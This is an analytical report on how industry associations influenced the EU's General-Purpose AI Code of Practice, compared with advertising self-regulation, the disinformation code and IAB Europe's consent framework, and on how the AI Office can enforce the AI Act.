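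They argued that, under the Act, whether a model is capable or widespread enough for its provider to have extra duties is a separate question from which risks the provider must then assess. Capabilities matter to the first question, and in their view the drafters had wrongly applied them to the second. Recital 110 of the Act supports their argument, because it names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that these models could pose. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports it less. They quoted the part that mentions fundamental rights but left out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

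CDT argued that even under the drafters' narrow reading, discrimination may be specific to high-impact capabilities, because prejudice can grow with capability. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other civil society groups added that the change would weaken outside assessment, since assessors would look only at risks the provider had identified.

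The lawmakers' influence is easier to trace than industry's. Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office's experts the day they sent the letter, and he told Meyer afterwards that "the issues we raised have been considered". Two days later Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs drafting the Code, praised the letter's treatment of the law's scope and said she looked forward to more discussion. The public record contains no comparable statement by a drafter about Google and Microsoft's request.

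The final text then moved partly in the lawmakers' direction. Samwald and colleagues made fundamental rights one of five types of risk that signatories must consider, and non-discrimination is among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list possible risks. Discriminatory bias is also listed as a potential source of systemic risk. But discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A signatory that has listed it can drop it after concluding that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, has no significant impact on the EU market, or cannot spread at scale.

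The lawmakers therefore got a duty to look for discrimination risks into the Code, while Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had asked for. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, another member of the Parliament, called the Code a "compromise". Partnership on AI also welcomed the return of fundamental rights and attributed it to feedback on the earlier drafts. It didn't claim sole credit, and lawmakers and civil society groups had asked for the same thing.

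### The threat not to sign

Companies could put pressure on the drafters by refusing to sign the GPAI Code, which associations could not do because only providers can sign. The Code would have been of little use if the main providers had rejected it. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that without these companies the Code would be "a joke", and expected the drafters to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

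Meta and Google applied this pressure between the second and third drafts. On 4 February 2025, Meta's Joel Kaplan called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and opposed signing it, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). Google's Kent Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction". DIGIT reports that he criticised the provisions on copyright and third-party testing in particular, and hinted that Google might not sign.

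Five weeks later, the third draft contained weaker copyright measures but a stronger requirement for outside assessment. If Google's hint had an effect, it was only on the copyright measures. The drafters then restored some of those measures and kept outside evaluation, and Google signed anyway. Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) reports the 30 July announcement. Google's signature evidently did not depend on removing outside evaluation, and no public evidence suggests that it depended on the treatment of discrimination.

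A threat not to sign works best for a company that would accept a somewhat weaker code. If the drafters think a company will sign anyway, they have no reason to make concessions to it. The same is true if they think it will never sign, which may have limited Meta's influence after February.

An association can pass on such a threat, as CCIA Europe did in December 2024, but can't carry it out. Each developer made its own decision, and Google and Meta decided differently. An association could make the threat more credible by getting its members to promise to refuse together, but there is no public sign that any did. If the drafters made a concession because they feared losing Google, it should be attributed to Google, even if CCIA Europe had delivered the same warning.

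### What research on EU lobbying found

Studies of many decisions can show what usually helps a lobby group, but not who changed a particular clause. *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying* (Klüver, 2011) examined 56 policy issues on which the Commission had consulted the public. It combined a survey of interest groups with a computer analysis of their submissions to establish each group's position and whether policy had moved toward it. Groups did better when their side was larger relative to the opposing side. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect.

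Klüver developed this in a 2013 book, *Lobbying in the European Union*, with data on more than 2,600 groups. There, too, influence depends on the whole coalition on one side of an issue, including groups that never coordinate. A coalition had more influence if its members together could offer EU institutions more information, public support and economic power.

It is risky to credit a single association with a change to the GPAI Code. On outside assessment and copyright, CCIA Europe was on the same side as several other associations and the largest model providers. If it had stayed silent, the coalition would have lost one member and very little of its economic power.

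In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) compared the positions of more than 1,000 lobby groups and companies with the outcomes of 70 legislative proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful than citizen groups overall, but it did better when an issue caused little conflict.

Part of the reason is that business often wants to keep things as they are, while a new proposal usually means more regulation. A business group can soften a law considerably and still end up further from its ideal than before. The finding therefore reflects a weakness in the preference attainment method as much as it reflects the power of business.

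The GPAI Code fits the pattern reasonably well. Providers got a later deadline for safety reports, a technical point that attracted little public attention. Technology associations failed to remove outside evaluation, which civil society and researchers defended. On discrimination, companies got what they wanted in March but lost part of it after lawmakers objected in public. But these clauses are too few to test the theory, and the Code differs from the laws in the study because members of the Parliament had no vote on it and could only write letters and ask for meetings.

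### Capture and evidence in AI policy

Regulatory capture is a stronger claim than influence, because it means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. One would also have to show that the industry caused the match and that the public is worse off.

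For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. These counts don't measure how well each channel works. But if agenda-setting is as important as the experts believe, comparing drafts will miss a lot of influence, because agenda-setting takes effect before anyone has written a draft.

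Tran and colleagues looked for one kind of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. In their November 2026 study, they collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations related to AI, after excluding very short comments and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Companies cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as companies did, universities 2.4 times and trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times. Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their conclusion is reasonable for cited evidence, but a company's most valuable information is often about its own models, and it can give this information to a regulator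 without citing a source.

The study is more informative about how associations differ from their members. Associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of companies and government sources at 2.3 times, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited research articles. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which associations make the legal case while companies rely on informal sources. CCIA's legal paper and its later complaints that the drafters were exceeding the AI Act fit that description. Such legal arguments may have mattered in the discrimination case, so an association could have had some influence without mentioning discrimination.

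The study can't show whether any of this changed a regulator's mind. Many of the consultations had not led to regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcomes to compare with the comments. They also cite earlier research that found at best a weak relationship between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

### Evidence for and against an association's influence

These observations would support a claim that an association changed a clause:

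- The association asked for the specific change in a dated document, before the drafters made it and before any of its large members asked.
- Distinctive wording from its paper appears in the code, and not in an earlier paper by a company.
- The change mainly helps members that had no access of their own, such as small companies that build on other companies' models.
- A drafter confirms that the association's argument was the reason, and the drafting records agree.

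These would count against it:

- The change was already in an internal draft when the association made its request.
- Large members had asked for the same thing in meetings that the association could not attend.
- The drafters conceded the point to win a particular company's signature.
- They made the same change to clauses that the association had not mentioned, for a reason they had given before it began lobbying.
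- The only source for the claim is the association itself, or an opponent who wants to show that lobbyists wrote the code.

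## Judging codes that associations run themselves: advertising and online platforms

When an association runs a code itself, its influence is clear without tracing drafts and meetings. It is harder to judge whether the association will enforce the code against the companies that fund it. Advertising has the longest record, going back to a French body founded in 1935. Online platforms and advertising technology have shorter and much worse records.

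### How a complaint about an advertisement travels

In most European countries, advertisers, advertising agencies and media companies have agreed on a code of advertising practice and set up a self-regulatory organisation to apply it. This organisation judges advertisements and does not represent companies, so it is not an industry association, but associations usually helped to found it and write its code.

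The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA) connects these national bodies. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists as members 28 self-regulatory organisations, 14 organisations representing advertisers, agencies and media, and three digital companies (Google, Meta and TikTok). EASA also lobbies EU policymakers to give advertising self-regulation a recognised place alongside the law.

Ireland is a good example of how the system works because the Irish Advertising Standards Authority publishes unusually full figures. Anyone can complain free of charge. According to the authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), staff first check the complaint against the code and, if it warrants an investigation, ask the advertiser for comments. The burden is then on the advertiser to show that the advertisement complied. Staff can settle simpler cases informally. They send the rest to the Independent Complaints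 Council, a jury of 11 to 15 people from inside and outside the advertising industry, with an independent chair.

Either side can ask a separate panel for a review on the grounds of new evidence, a clear error or a serious flaw in the process. The panel can only send the case back, and the Council makes the final decision. There were two requests for review in 2025.

The Authority resolved 881 complaints that year:

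| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| No basis for an investigation | 307 |
| Investigated and settled informally | 244 |
| Outside the Authority's remit | 157 |
| Complainant did not supply further information | 83 |
| Council found a breach | 80 |
| Council found no breach | 10 |

The Council upheld 89% of the complaints it considered. Those upheld complaints made up only 9% of all the complaints the Authority resolved. Neither figure alone is a good measure of how tough the Council is or whether complaining is worthwhile, because staff decide which cases the Council sees. The Council can check the staff's work by calling in any case they have settled informally, and in 2025 it reviewed 63 advertisements that they had dealt with.

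The European figures need similar care. EASA's *European Trends in Advertising Complaints, Copy Advice and Pre-Clearance* (2025) counts 52,715 complaints about 32,099 advertisements in 2024. The text calls this a 5.5% increase, but the accompanying figures show a fall of that size, from 55,790. The British, German and Dutch bodies received 90% of the complaints. Portugal's received six, Luxembourg's three and Serbia's none, more likely because few people there know they can complain than because advertisers are exceptionally honest.

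EASA also reports that juries upheld 33% of complaints on average, but this is an average of national percentages, so Luxembourg's three complaints count as much as the UK's 37,028. The figures for speed are more persuasive. The national bodies resolved 56% of complaints within a week and 89% within a month, far faster than a court, even if staff immediately rejected many of the complaints that were resolved fastest.

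### Who judges, who pays and what happens to offenders

EASA's *Best Practice Self-Regulatory Model* (2004) recommends a jury with an independent chair and a majority of independent members. Any jurors from the industry would serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates. National practice varies. The International Council for Advertising Self-Regulation (ICAS) brings together advertising self-regulatory bodies from around the world. Its *2025 Global Factbook of Advertising Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2025) lists France, Italy, Portugal and Spain among the countries where every juror comes from outside the advertising sector. In Ireland and Belgium, at least half do. In many of the other bodies it covers, industry professionals form the majority.

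The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges advertisements without knowing which advertisers fund it. Two separate companies collect a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space and pass the money to the ASA without naming the contributors. This makes it hard for an advertiser that loses a case to punish the ASA by withholding money. According to ASA's *2025 Financial Report* (2026), levies supplied £11.1 million of its £12.6 million income. Ireland also has a levy, which the Irish body, then called ASAI, put at 0.2% of advertisers' media spending in 2022. Membership fees are more common worldwide, but a large member can threaten to take its fee elsewhere.

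Online advertising is making the British arrangement harder to sustain. It now accounts for about three-quarters of UK advertising spending, and the company that collects the levy is still trying to persuade the large platforms to charge it to advertisers who buy from them directly. Digital platforms contributed £1.03 million to the ASA through EASA in 2025. Google finances a fund that helps EASA and the national bodies buy digital tools, and Google and Meta each have a representative on EASA's board. There is no evidence that this money has influenced a ruling, but it comes from a few known companies, and the levy was designed to avoid that kind of dependence.

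The sanctions are mostly commercial. EASA's *The Benefits* lists changing or withdrawing the advertisement, publishing the decision, making repeat offenders get advance approval for their advertisements, expelling them from trade organisations and, in extreme cases, referring them to the authorities. If an advertiser ignores a ruling, the self-regulatory body asks the media to stop running the advertisement. EASA's 2004 model calls the media's refusal to run it perhaps the most effective way to enforce a disputed decision. Refusal works because the advertiser needs newspapers or broadcasters to reach its audience, and they have other customers.

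The ASA can't impose fines, as the National Law Review notes, but if none of this deters an advertiser, it can refer the company to Trading Standards, the UK's public consumer protection enforcers. The ASA stresses on its page *Trading Standards referrals* that Trading Standards decides independently whether to investigate. Such referrals are very rare, which could mean either that the threat works well or that nobody carries it out.

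The threat matters because a published ruling may embarrass a bank but evidently does little to deter an influencer who has already ignored several. In Ireland, 30 people accounted for 65% of the reports about influencers in 2025. The Irish body has therefore agreed to give the state's consumer protection commission the names and usernames of repeat offenders every quarter.

On the whole, the system gets advertisements changed. In the UK, ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* counts 22,383 advertisements amended or removed that year. (CAP, the Committee of Advertising Practice, writes the British codes.) The figure doesn't show how many misleading advertisements went uncaught, or how many had already misled people before they were removed.

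### Food advertising to children

The juries described so far apply general rules such as "do not mislead". In 2007 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), an association of brand owners, launched a much narrower code, the EU Pledge. Under it, 21 food and drink companies, which account for over 80% of EU spending on food and drink marketing, promise not to advertise products to children under 13 on television, in print or online unless the products meet common nutritional criteria.

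WFA pays outside monitors to check compliance. Ebiquity, a media consultancy, reviews television, and EASA reviews websites, social media profiles and influencers' posts. WFA (2025) reported these results for 2024, which can be set beside those that WFA (2022) had given for 2021:

| Medium | Compliance in 2021 | Compliance in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 98.84% | 98.70% |
| Company websites | 96.49% | 90.48% |
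| Social media profiles | 96.53% | 96.71% |
| Influencers | 100% | 87.83% |

In the 2024 figures for digital media, content fails if it appeals mainly to children under 13 or may breach the advertising industry's general codes. Of 115 influencer posts, 14 failed, and only two of those appealed mainly to children. The monitors may have applied the general codes differently in 2021, so the drop from 100% compliance does not prove that influencers' behaviour got worse.

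Compliance on television is high, but independent researchers are much more pessimistic about what children see. *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products to children* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) reviewed the evidence on statutory and voluntary rules in several countries. Industry-sponsored reports showed very high adherence to voluntary codes, but peer-reviewed papers showed that children were still exposed to a great deal of advertising for less healthy food. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein concluded that companies could follow the codes without sufficiently reducing that exposure.

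Kelly and colleagues (2019) confirmed the second half of this in *Global benchmarking of children's exposure to television advertising of unhealthy foods and beverages across 22 countries*. They applied a single nutritional standard, from the World Health Organization's European office, to recordings made between 2008 and 2017. Advertisements for products that failed the standard outnumbered those for products that passed by four to one. At children's peak viewing times, countries with industry programmes had more advertisements for failing products than countries with no policy. This doesn't mean that the programmes caused the advertising, because companies are most likely to offer a pledge where they advertise heavily and politicians are already complaining.

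Both sets of findings can be true because the Pledge defines advertising "to children" by the share of children in the audience. Since 2022, a television programme has counted only if children under 13 make up at least 30% of its viewers. The earlier threshold was 35%, for children under 12. Suppose a cartoon has 100,000 viewers, 60% of them under 13, and a family talent show has two million, 20% of them under 13. A chocolate advertisement would break the Pledge during the cartoon, where it would reach 60,000 children, but comply during the talent show, where it would reach 400,000.

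According to WFA's own figures, the average child in six EU countries in early 2024 saw 1.05 television advertisements a day from Pledge companies, of which 0.88 (84%) were for products that failed the nutritional criteria. For viewers of all ages, the share was 88% (3.30 out of 3.77). Children saw far fewer of these advertisements than the average viewer, but the mix of products was almost the same. If the Pledge had greatly changed what children see, the share for children should have been well below 88%.

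WFA regards the exposure as relatively low, and one advertisement a day is not many. There is also evidence that restrictions work where they apply, though a ban on advertising around one kind of programme gives companies a reason to advertise around another. *Food marketing aimed at children remains a key focus* (Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, 2025) reports that a Dutch government monitor found food advertisements had become rare around programmes on children's channels such as Nickelodeon, while newer marketing channels were attracting more attention.

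The Pledge is narrow, and its enforcement is also weak. National advertising bodies don't open investigations based on the monitoring, and the results for individual companies remain confidential. A separate complaints procedure uses panels drawn from the national bodies, but consumer groups quoted by COFACE (2021), a federation of family organisations, called it "too slow, obscure, inconsistent, and lenient". These groups were campaigning for legal bans, so they had no reason to judge the procedure generously. Still, publishing each company's results would be an easy way to answer their criticism.

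Since January 2026, UK law has banned advertisements for less healthy food on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online media, replacing the industry's own definition of the problem. The industry's enforcement body, the ASA, still handles the cases, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, pays it to do so under an agreement between them. Parliament evidently trusted the ASA to apply a rule but did not trust the industry to decide how much the rule should cover.

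### The disinformation code and the associations that signed it

Platforms, advertisers and their associations wrote the 2018 *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* themselves, after the Commission had set out what it wanted. The code shows how little an association can commit to by signing. Under its terms, associations that sign "are not entering into obligations on behalf of their members". They promise only to make their members aware of the code and to encourage them to join it or respect its principles, "as appropriate".

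This mattered most for advertising revenue, because one aim of the code was to stop advertisements from financing websites that spread disinformation, which requires the cooperation of the companies that buy the advertisements. WFA (2018) announced that it had helped to develop the code and that brand owners could sign up if they wished. Months later, the Commission noted that four national associations had joined but no companies from the advertising side had, according to a question-and-answer page republished by EUbusiness (2019).

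Reporting through associations also hid what individual companies did. WFA reported on advertisers, the European Association of Communications Agencies on agencies and IAB Europe on the online advertising industry, all in aggregate. Such a report can show that advertisers in general use tools to avoid disreputable sites, but not which advertisers don't. This problem was smaller where members signed for themselves. DOT Europe, the platforms' association, added little by signing, but it also hid little, because several of its members signed too.

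The code had no jury. A signatory that suspected another of breaking its commitments could tell the others, who might discuss the matter in a plenary meeting. If they concluded that the company was unwilling to comply, they could "invite" it to withdraw. This was the heaviest sanction, although any signatory could already leave whenever it liked. When the code came out, *EU*, a statement by the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, criticised its vague commitments and lack of an accountable mechanism.

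Two official evaluations in 2020 came to similar conclusions. In May, the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services, which represents national media regulators, found that the platforms' measures were too general. The regulators could not tell whether platforms had complied in each country, because the platforms controlled the data and their reports lacked the necessary country-level detail. The group recommended moving from self-regulation to co-regulation. In September, the Commission acknowledged that the code had made platforms more transparent but found that it lacked common definitions, had gaps in its commitments, was applied inconsistently across platforms and countries, and had limits inherent in self-regulation.

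The signatories published a stronger version in June 2022, following detailed guidance from the European Commission. It had 44 commitments, up from 21, and large platforms had to report every six months using agreed indicators. Companies could still choose which commitments to accept. On its page about the signatories, the Commission wrote that it did not endorse the code, although it considered that the text as a whole met its expectations.

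Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. Other companies stayed but dropped commitments. In January 2025, Axios reported that Google had told the Commission it would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained formal status under the Digital Services Act. The Commission and the board of national digital regulators approved that status on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. According to disinfocode.eu, this changed the code from a code of practice to a code of conduct.

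The change matters because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the audit now covers the commitments they have accepted. A platform can also use the code to show that it is reducing the risks the Act requires it to address. The code therefore became more enforceable in 2025, but Google's decision left fewer commitments to enforce. Companies had been willing to make some promises only while nobody could enforce them, and critics have raised the same concern about the GPAI Code.

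X remained subject to the law after it left the code. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading users with its blue verification badges, for shortcomings in its public archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data. The code had also covered advertising transparency and researchers' access. The Commission could impose the fine without relying on the code, whereas the other signatories had no power to fine X.

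### IAB Europe and the consent framework

IAB Europe, the association for digital advertising, had far more control over its own scheme. In 2018, as the GDPR came into application, it launched the Transparency and Consent Framework, a set of rules and technical specifications meant to help companies show that people had agreed to the use of their data for advertising. It works like this:

1. A website shows visitors a pop-up supplied by a consent management platform, a company registered with IAB Europe.
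2. The visitor accepts or refuses various uses of personal data, and the platform records the choices in a coded sequence of characters called a TC String.
3. The platform passes the string to advertising companies registered under the framework, often during the automated auctions that decide which advertisement the visitor will see.
4. Each company reads the string to find out what it may do with the visitor's data.

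IAB Europe wrote the policies, kept the register of participating companies and could suspend those that broke the rules. This was much stronger on paper than the disinformation code, but many websites did not follow it. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) found 141 websites that registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything and 27 that recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. Of the 560 websites tested in more detail, 54% had at least one suspected violation.

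After a series of complaints, the Belgian data protection authority ruled against IAB Europe in February 2022. It decided that the strings were personal data and that IAB Europe was jointly responsible for processing them as a "controller" under the GDPR, rejecting the association's argument that it merely provided a standard for others to use. The authority therefore held the association responsible for having no valid legal basis for the processing, giving users too little information and not doing enough to make sure that the strings were genuine. It fined the association €250,000 and ordered it to present a plan for fixing the framework within two months.

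IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, a division of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which put two questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-604/22 that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as the IP address of the visitor's device, even if IAB Europe can't make that link without help from others. It also ruled that an association can be a joint controller without seeing the data, if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps decide why and how it takes place. But the association does not automatically share responsibility for what companies do with the data afterwards, such as targeting advertisements.

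In May 2025 the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but then ruled on the substance itself. It held that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the creation and use of the strings within the framework, and it upheld the fine. It rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for the processing in the advertising auctions. Both sides claimed to have won, with some justification, because the judgment made the association answerable for its own system but left its members answerable for most of what they do with the results.

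The Court of Justice relied partly on IAB Europe's power to make rules binding on participants and to suspend those that broke them, the same powers that make an association's code enforceable. An association that only publishes recommendations runs less risk of becoming a controller, so the judgment gives cautious associations some reason not to make their codes enforceable. The better option for a data protection code is to seek a regulator's approval under Article 40 of the GDPR, which the consent framework never had, before companies start to rely on the code.

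The ruling doesn't apply directly to AI safety. It concerns the GDPR's definition of a controller, and an association that publishes advice on testing models would not normally process anyone's personal data. The ruling is more relevant to copyright. If an association ran a register through which authors told AI developers not to use their work, it would be passing on individuals' choices in a format it had designed, much as IAB Europe did.

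### What an association would need to police AI companies

Advertising self-regulation works best where jurors are independent, decisions are public and an authority can take over when a company refuses to comply. The 2018 disinformation code met none of these conditions. IAB Europe's framework had strong authorities behind it, the data protection regulators, but they took years to act, and the association had no independent jury to deal with the websites in the meantime.

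AI now meets the condition of public authority fairly well, at least in the EU, where the AI Office can enforce the law behind the GPAI Code. But the Code has no independent jury. Its Signatory Taskforce is closer to the disinformation code's plenary meetings than to Ireland's Complaints Council. An industry association could set up a jury, but finding jurors would be difficult. The Irish Council's members are volunteers who met six times in 2025, and that schedule is enough for deciding whether a broadband advertisement is misleading. Judging a provider's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon takes much longer, and many of the people qualified to do it work for AI companies or hope to.

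Publication is even harder for general-purpose AI. Everyone can see an advertisement that a jury has condemned, and ICAS reports that its members publish about 80% of their decisions. Under the GPAI Code, most safety evidence goes to the AI Office and not to the public. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of how testers got around a safeguard would help others do the same. But outsiders can't complain about a breach they can't see, and advertising bodies depend on outsiders for most of their cases. In Europe, consumers make 90% of complaints.

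The copyright chapter is the exception. A publisher can often tell from its own server records whether a company's crawler ignored its robots.txt file. But under the Code, the publisher complains to the company itself, which then rules on its own conduct. A joint panel could hear the complaints that companies reject. It would have an independent chair and members nominated by both technology and rightsholders' associations, and a levy on developers would fund it. There would be many fairly similar cases, so published rulings could set useful precedents, as they do in advertising. No such panel exists, and the two sides would first have to agree on what its rules mean.

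The safety chapter also has no equivalent of a newspaper's refusal to run an advertisement. Cloud companies could in theory decline to offer a model whose provider had broken the Code. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, develop models themselves, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. WFA faced a competition claim in August 2024, when X sued it over an initiative that helped advertisers avoid placing advertisements next to harmful content, alleging an illegal boycott. WFA closed the initiative within days, saying the case had drained its resources.

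Expulsion would not be much of a threat either. An advertising body can lose almost any advertiser without losing its authority, because it covers thousands of others. An AI association has only a few members that train the most capable models, so expelling one of them, such as Google, would probably hurt the association more than the company.

Advertising bodies mostly act after publication. This is acceptable because a misleading advertisement does limited harm in a week and the advertiser can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are available for download. The closest equivalent in advertising to checking a model before release is pre-clearance, in which a body must approve an advertisement before it appears. EASA's members pre-cleared 77,059 advertisements in 2024, mostly for broadcast. To pre-clear AI models, an association would have to persuade providers to give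 it a power they did not want the AI Office to have.

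## Judging who can enforce the general-purpose AI code

No association polices the GPAI Code, so enforcement falls to the AI Office. Because the Code has no fines or other penalties of its own, the AI Office can punish a signatory that breaks a commitment only by showing that the signatory has also broken the AI Act.

Suppose a signatory releases a new flagship model without the outside evaluation that the Code requires. Article 55 of the Act obliges the company to evaluate the model and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The company could argue that its own tests were enough to meet this obligation. If the AI Office agrees, the company has broken its commitment under the Code without breaking the law.

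A company can also keep every commitment in the Code and still break the law, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stated that a gap in the Code "does not absolve" providers of their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An association that gets a clause deleted therefore removes a detailed standard but not the legal duty behind it.

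The Act gives the Code some weight. Under Article 89, the AI Office may monitor whether providers adhere to codes of practice. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. The article doesn't specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, so a company could ask for a lower fine because it signed, and the Commission could treat a broken commitment as a reason for a higher one.

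### The AI Office's powers

The powers formally belong to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information from a provider | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
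| 93 | Request steps to comply, measures to reduce risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | For measures to reduce risk, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is €9 billion. A company with a turnover of €50 million could still be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

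Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider on the separate ground of refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. This makes vague commitments easier to enforce, because the AI Office can easily prove that a company did not answer a request.

Under Article 93, if a provider under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. Signing the Code does not make a provider's commitments binding.

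The AI Office prefers not to start with any of these powers. On its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the first tool of choice and writes that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" 2026, when the powers took effect. The dialogues may well be the quickest way to fix a problem, but they are private, so when a company changes its practices after one, outsiders have no decision to read.

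### Signing all, part or none of the Code

All three kinds of company in the table have the same legal duties and face the same maximum fine. They differ in how they prove compliance and in how much the AI Office is likely to ask of them.

| | Signed the whole Code, such as Google | Signed one chapter, as xAI did | Signed nothing, such as Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Adherence to the Code | The Code for safety and security, other adequate means for transparency and copyright | Other adequate means |
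| What the AI Office monitors | Adherence to the Code | Adherence to that chapter, and the company's own measures for the rest | The company's own measures |
| Requests for information and model access | Probably fewer | Probably more on the two missing chapters | Possibly more, over the model's whole life |

The last row is based on the FAQ, in which the European Commission warns that it will understand less about how non-signatories comply and will typically need more detail from them. The Commission also promised that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time after signing to carry out a commitment, for example on cybersecurity. Companies that signed in the summer of 2025 can hardly still rely on this promise at the end of 2026.

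A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version, so nobody can add to a company's commitments without its consent. The law still applies to a company that leaves.

The Code also affects companies that don't sign it. The Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's. Meta refused to sign, but its safety measures may still be judged against the Code. An association that weakens a clause therefore probably makes compliance easier for non-signatories too.

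### What replaced the performance indicators

A key performance indicator is an agreed measure of whether a company is doing what it promised. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had many of these indicators, and its chairs wrote that they had spent much of their time refining them. The third draft, three months later, had none. In it, the chairs said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and told readers not to expect indicators in the final text.

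Article 56 of the AI Act left them free to do this. It requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes with commitments or measures, including key performance indicators "as appropriate". Signatories should report regularly on their actions and the results, measured against the indicators as appropriate. Both the indicators and the reporting have to reflect differences in companies' size and capacity.

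The chairs did not say why they dropped the indicators or credit anyone with the idea. The change suited the associations that wanted a simpler Code, but their main public complaints that winter were about other things. A general demand for simplicity is weak evidence that an association caused this particular cut.

Cutting the common indicators made the Code harder to enforce in one respect. The AI Office could have used them to compare companies with each other and over time, as the stronger disinformation code of 2022 was meant to allow for platforms. Companies now write narrative reports instead, and each chooses much of what it describes. But indicators can also reward the wrong thing, because a company that has to report how many safety tests it ran can run a lot of easy ones.

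The AI Office can still check quite a few commitments in the final text from dates and documents:

- whether a report on a serious incident arrived by its deadline;
- whether a model's safety report arrived by the launch date, or an interim one did if the company used the extension;
- whether a company that claims it could not find outside evaluators actually looked for them early enough;
- whether it has published information about its web crawlers.

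Outsiders can check only the last of these themselves. A good reporting record can mislead even the AI Office. If a company reports nine incidents on time and never reports a tenth, its on-time rate looks like 100% when it should be 90%.

Guidance can make other commitments easier to check. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The analysis includes a detailed checklist for the measure that requires companies to assign four responsibilities: oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, so an official can see whether one of the four is missing. Commitment 8 also requires a "healthy risk culture", but a checklist won't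 settle whether a company has one.

### The campaign to delay the rules

In June 2025 technology associations were still trying to postpone the AI Act, the law behind the Code. CCIA Europe (2025) asked the Commission for a delay in its response to a consultation on plans to promote AI. The duties for GPAI providers would begin in less than two months, but the Code, the accompanying guidelines and the template for summarising training data were not yet available. CCIA Europe also wanted companies to have time to correct good-faith breaches before facing penalties.

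CCIA Europe had a point about the timetable, because the Code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties applied. But companies had known the duties since 2024, and the Act already delayed enforcement for another year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period for working with the AI Office. CCIA Europe was asking for more time in addition to that year, during which the Commission couldn't fine anyone.

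The campaign failed for general-purpose AI. Both the duties and the Commission's powers took effect on schedule.

Companies did get more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, its package to simplify the Act, on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively. TechStory notes that the deal did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

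Standards probably explain much of the difference. CCIA Europe had argued for postponement "in particular where standards are unavailable or delayed". Standards for high-risk systems were late, so the argument still applied to them in 2026. The best argument for waiting no longer applied to general-purpose models because the Code was finished.

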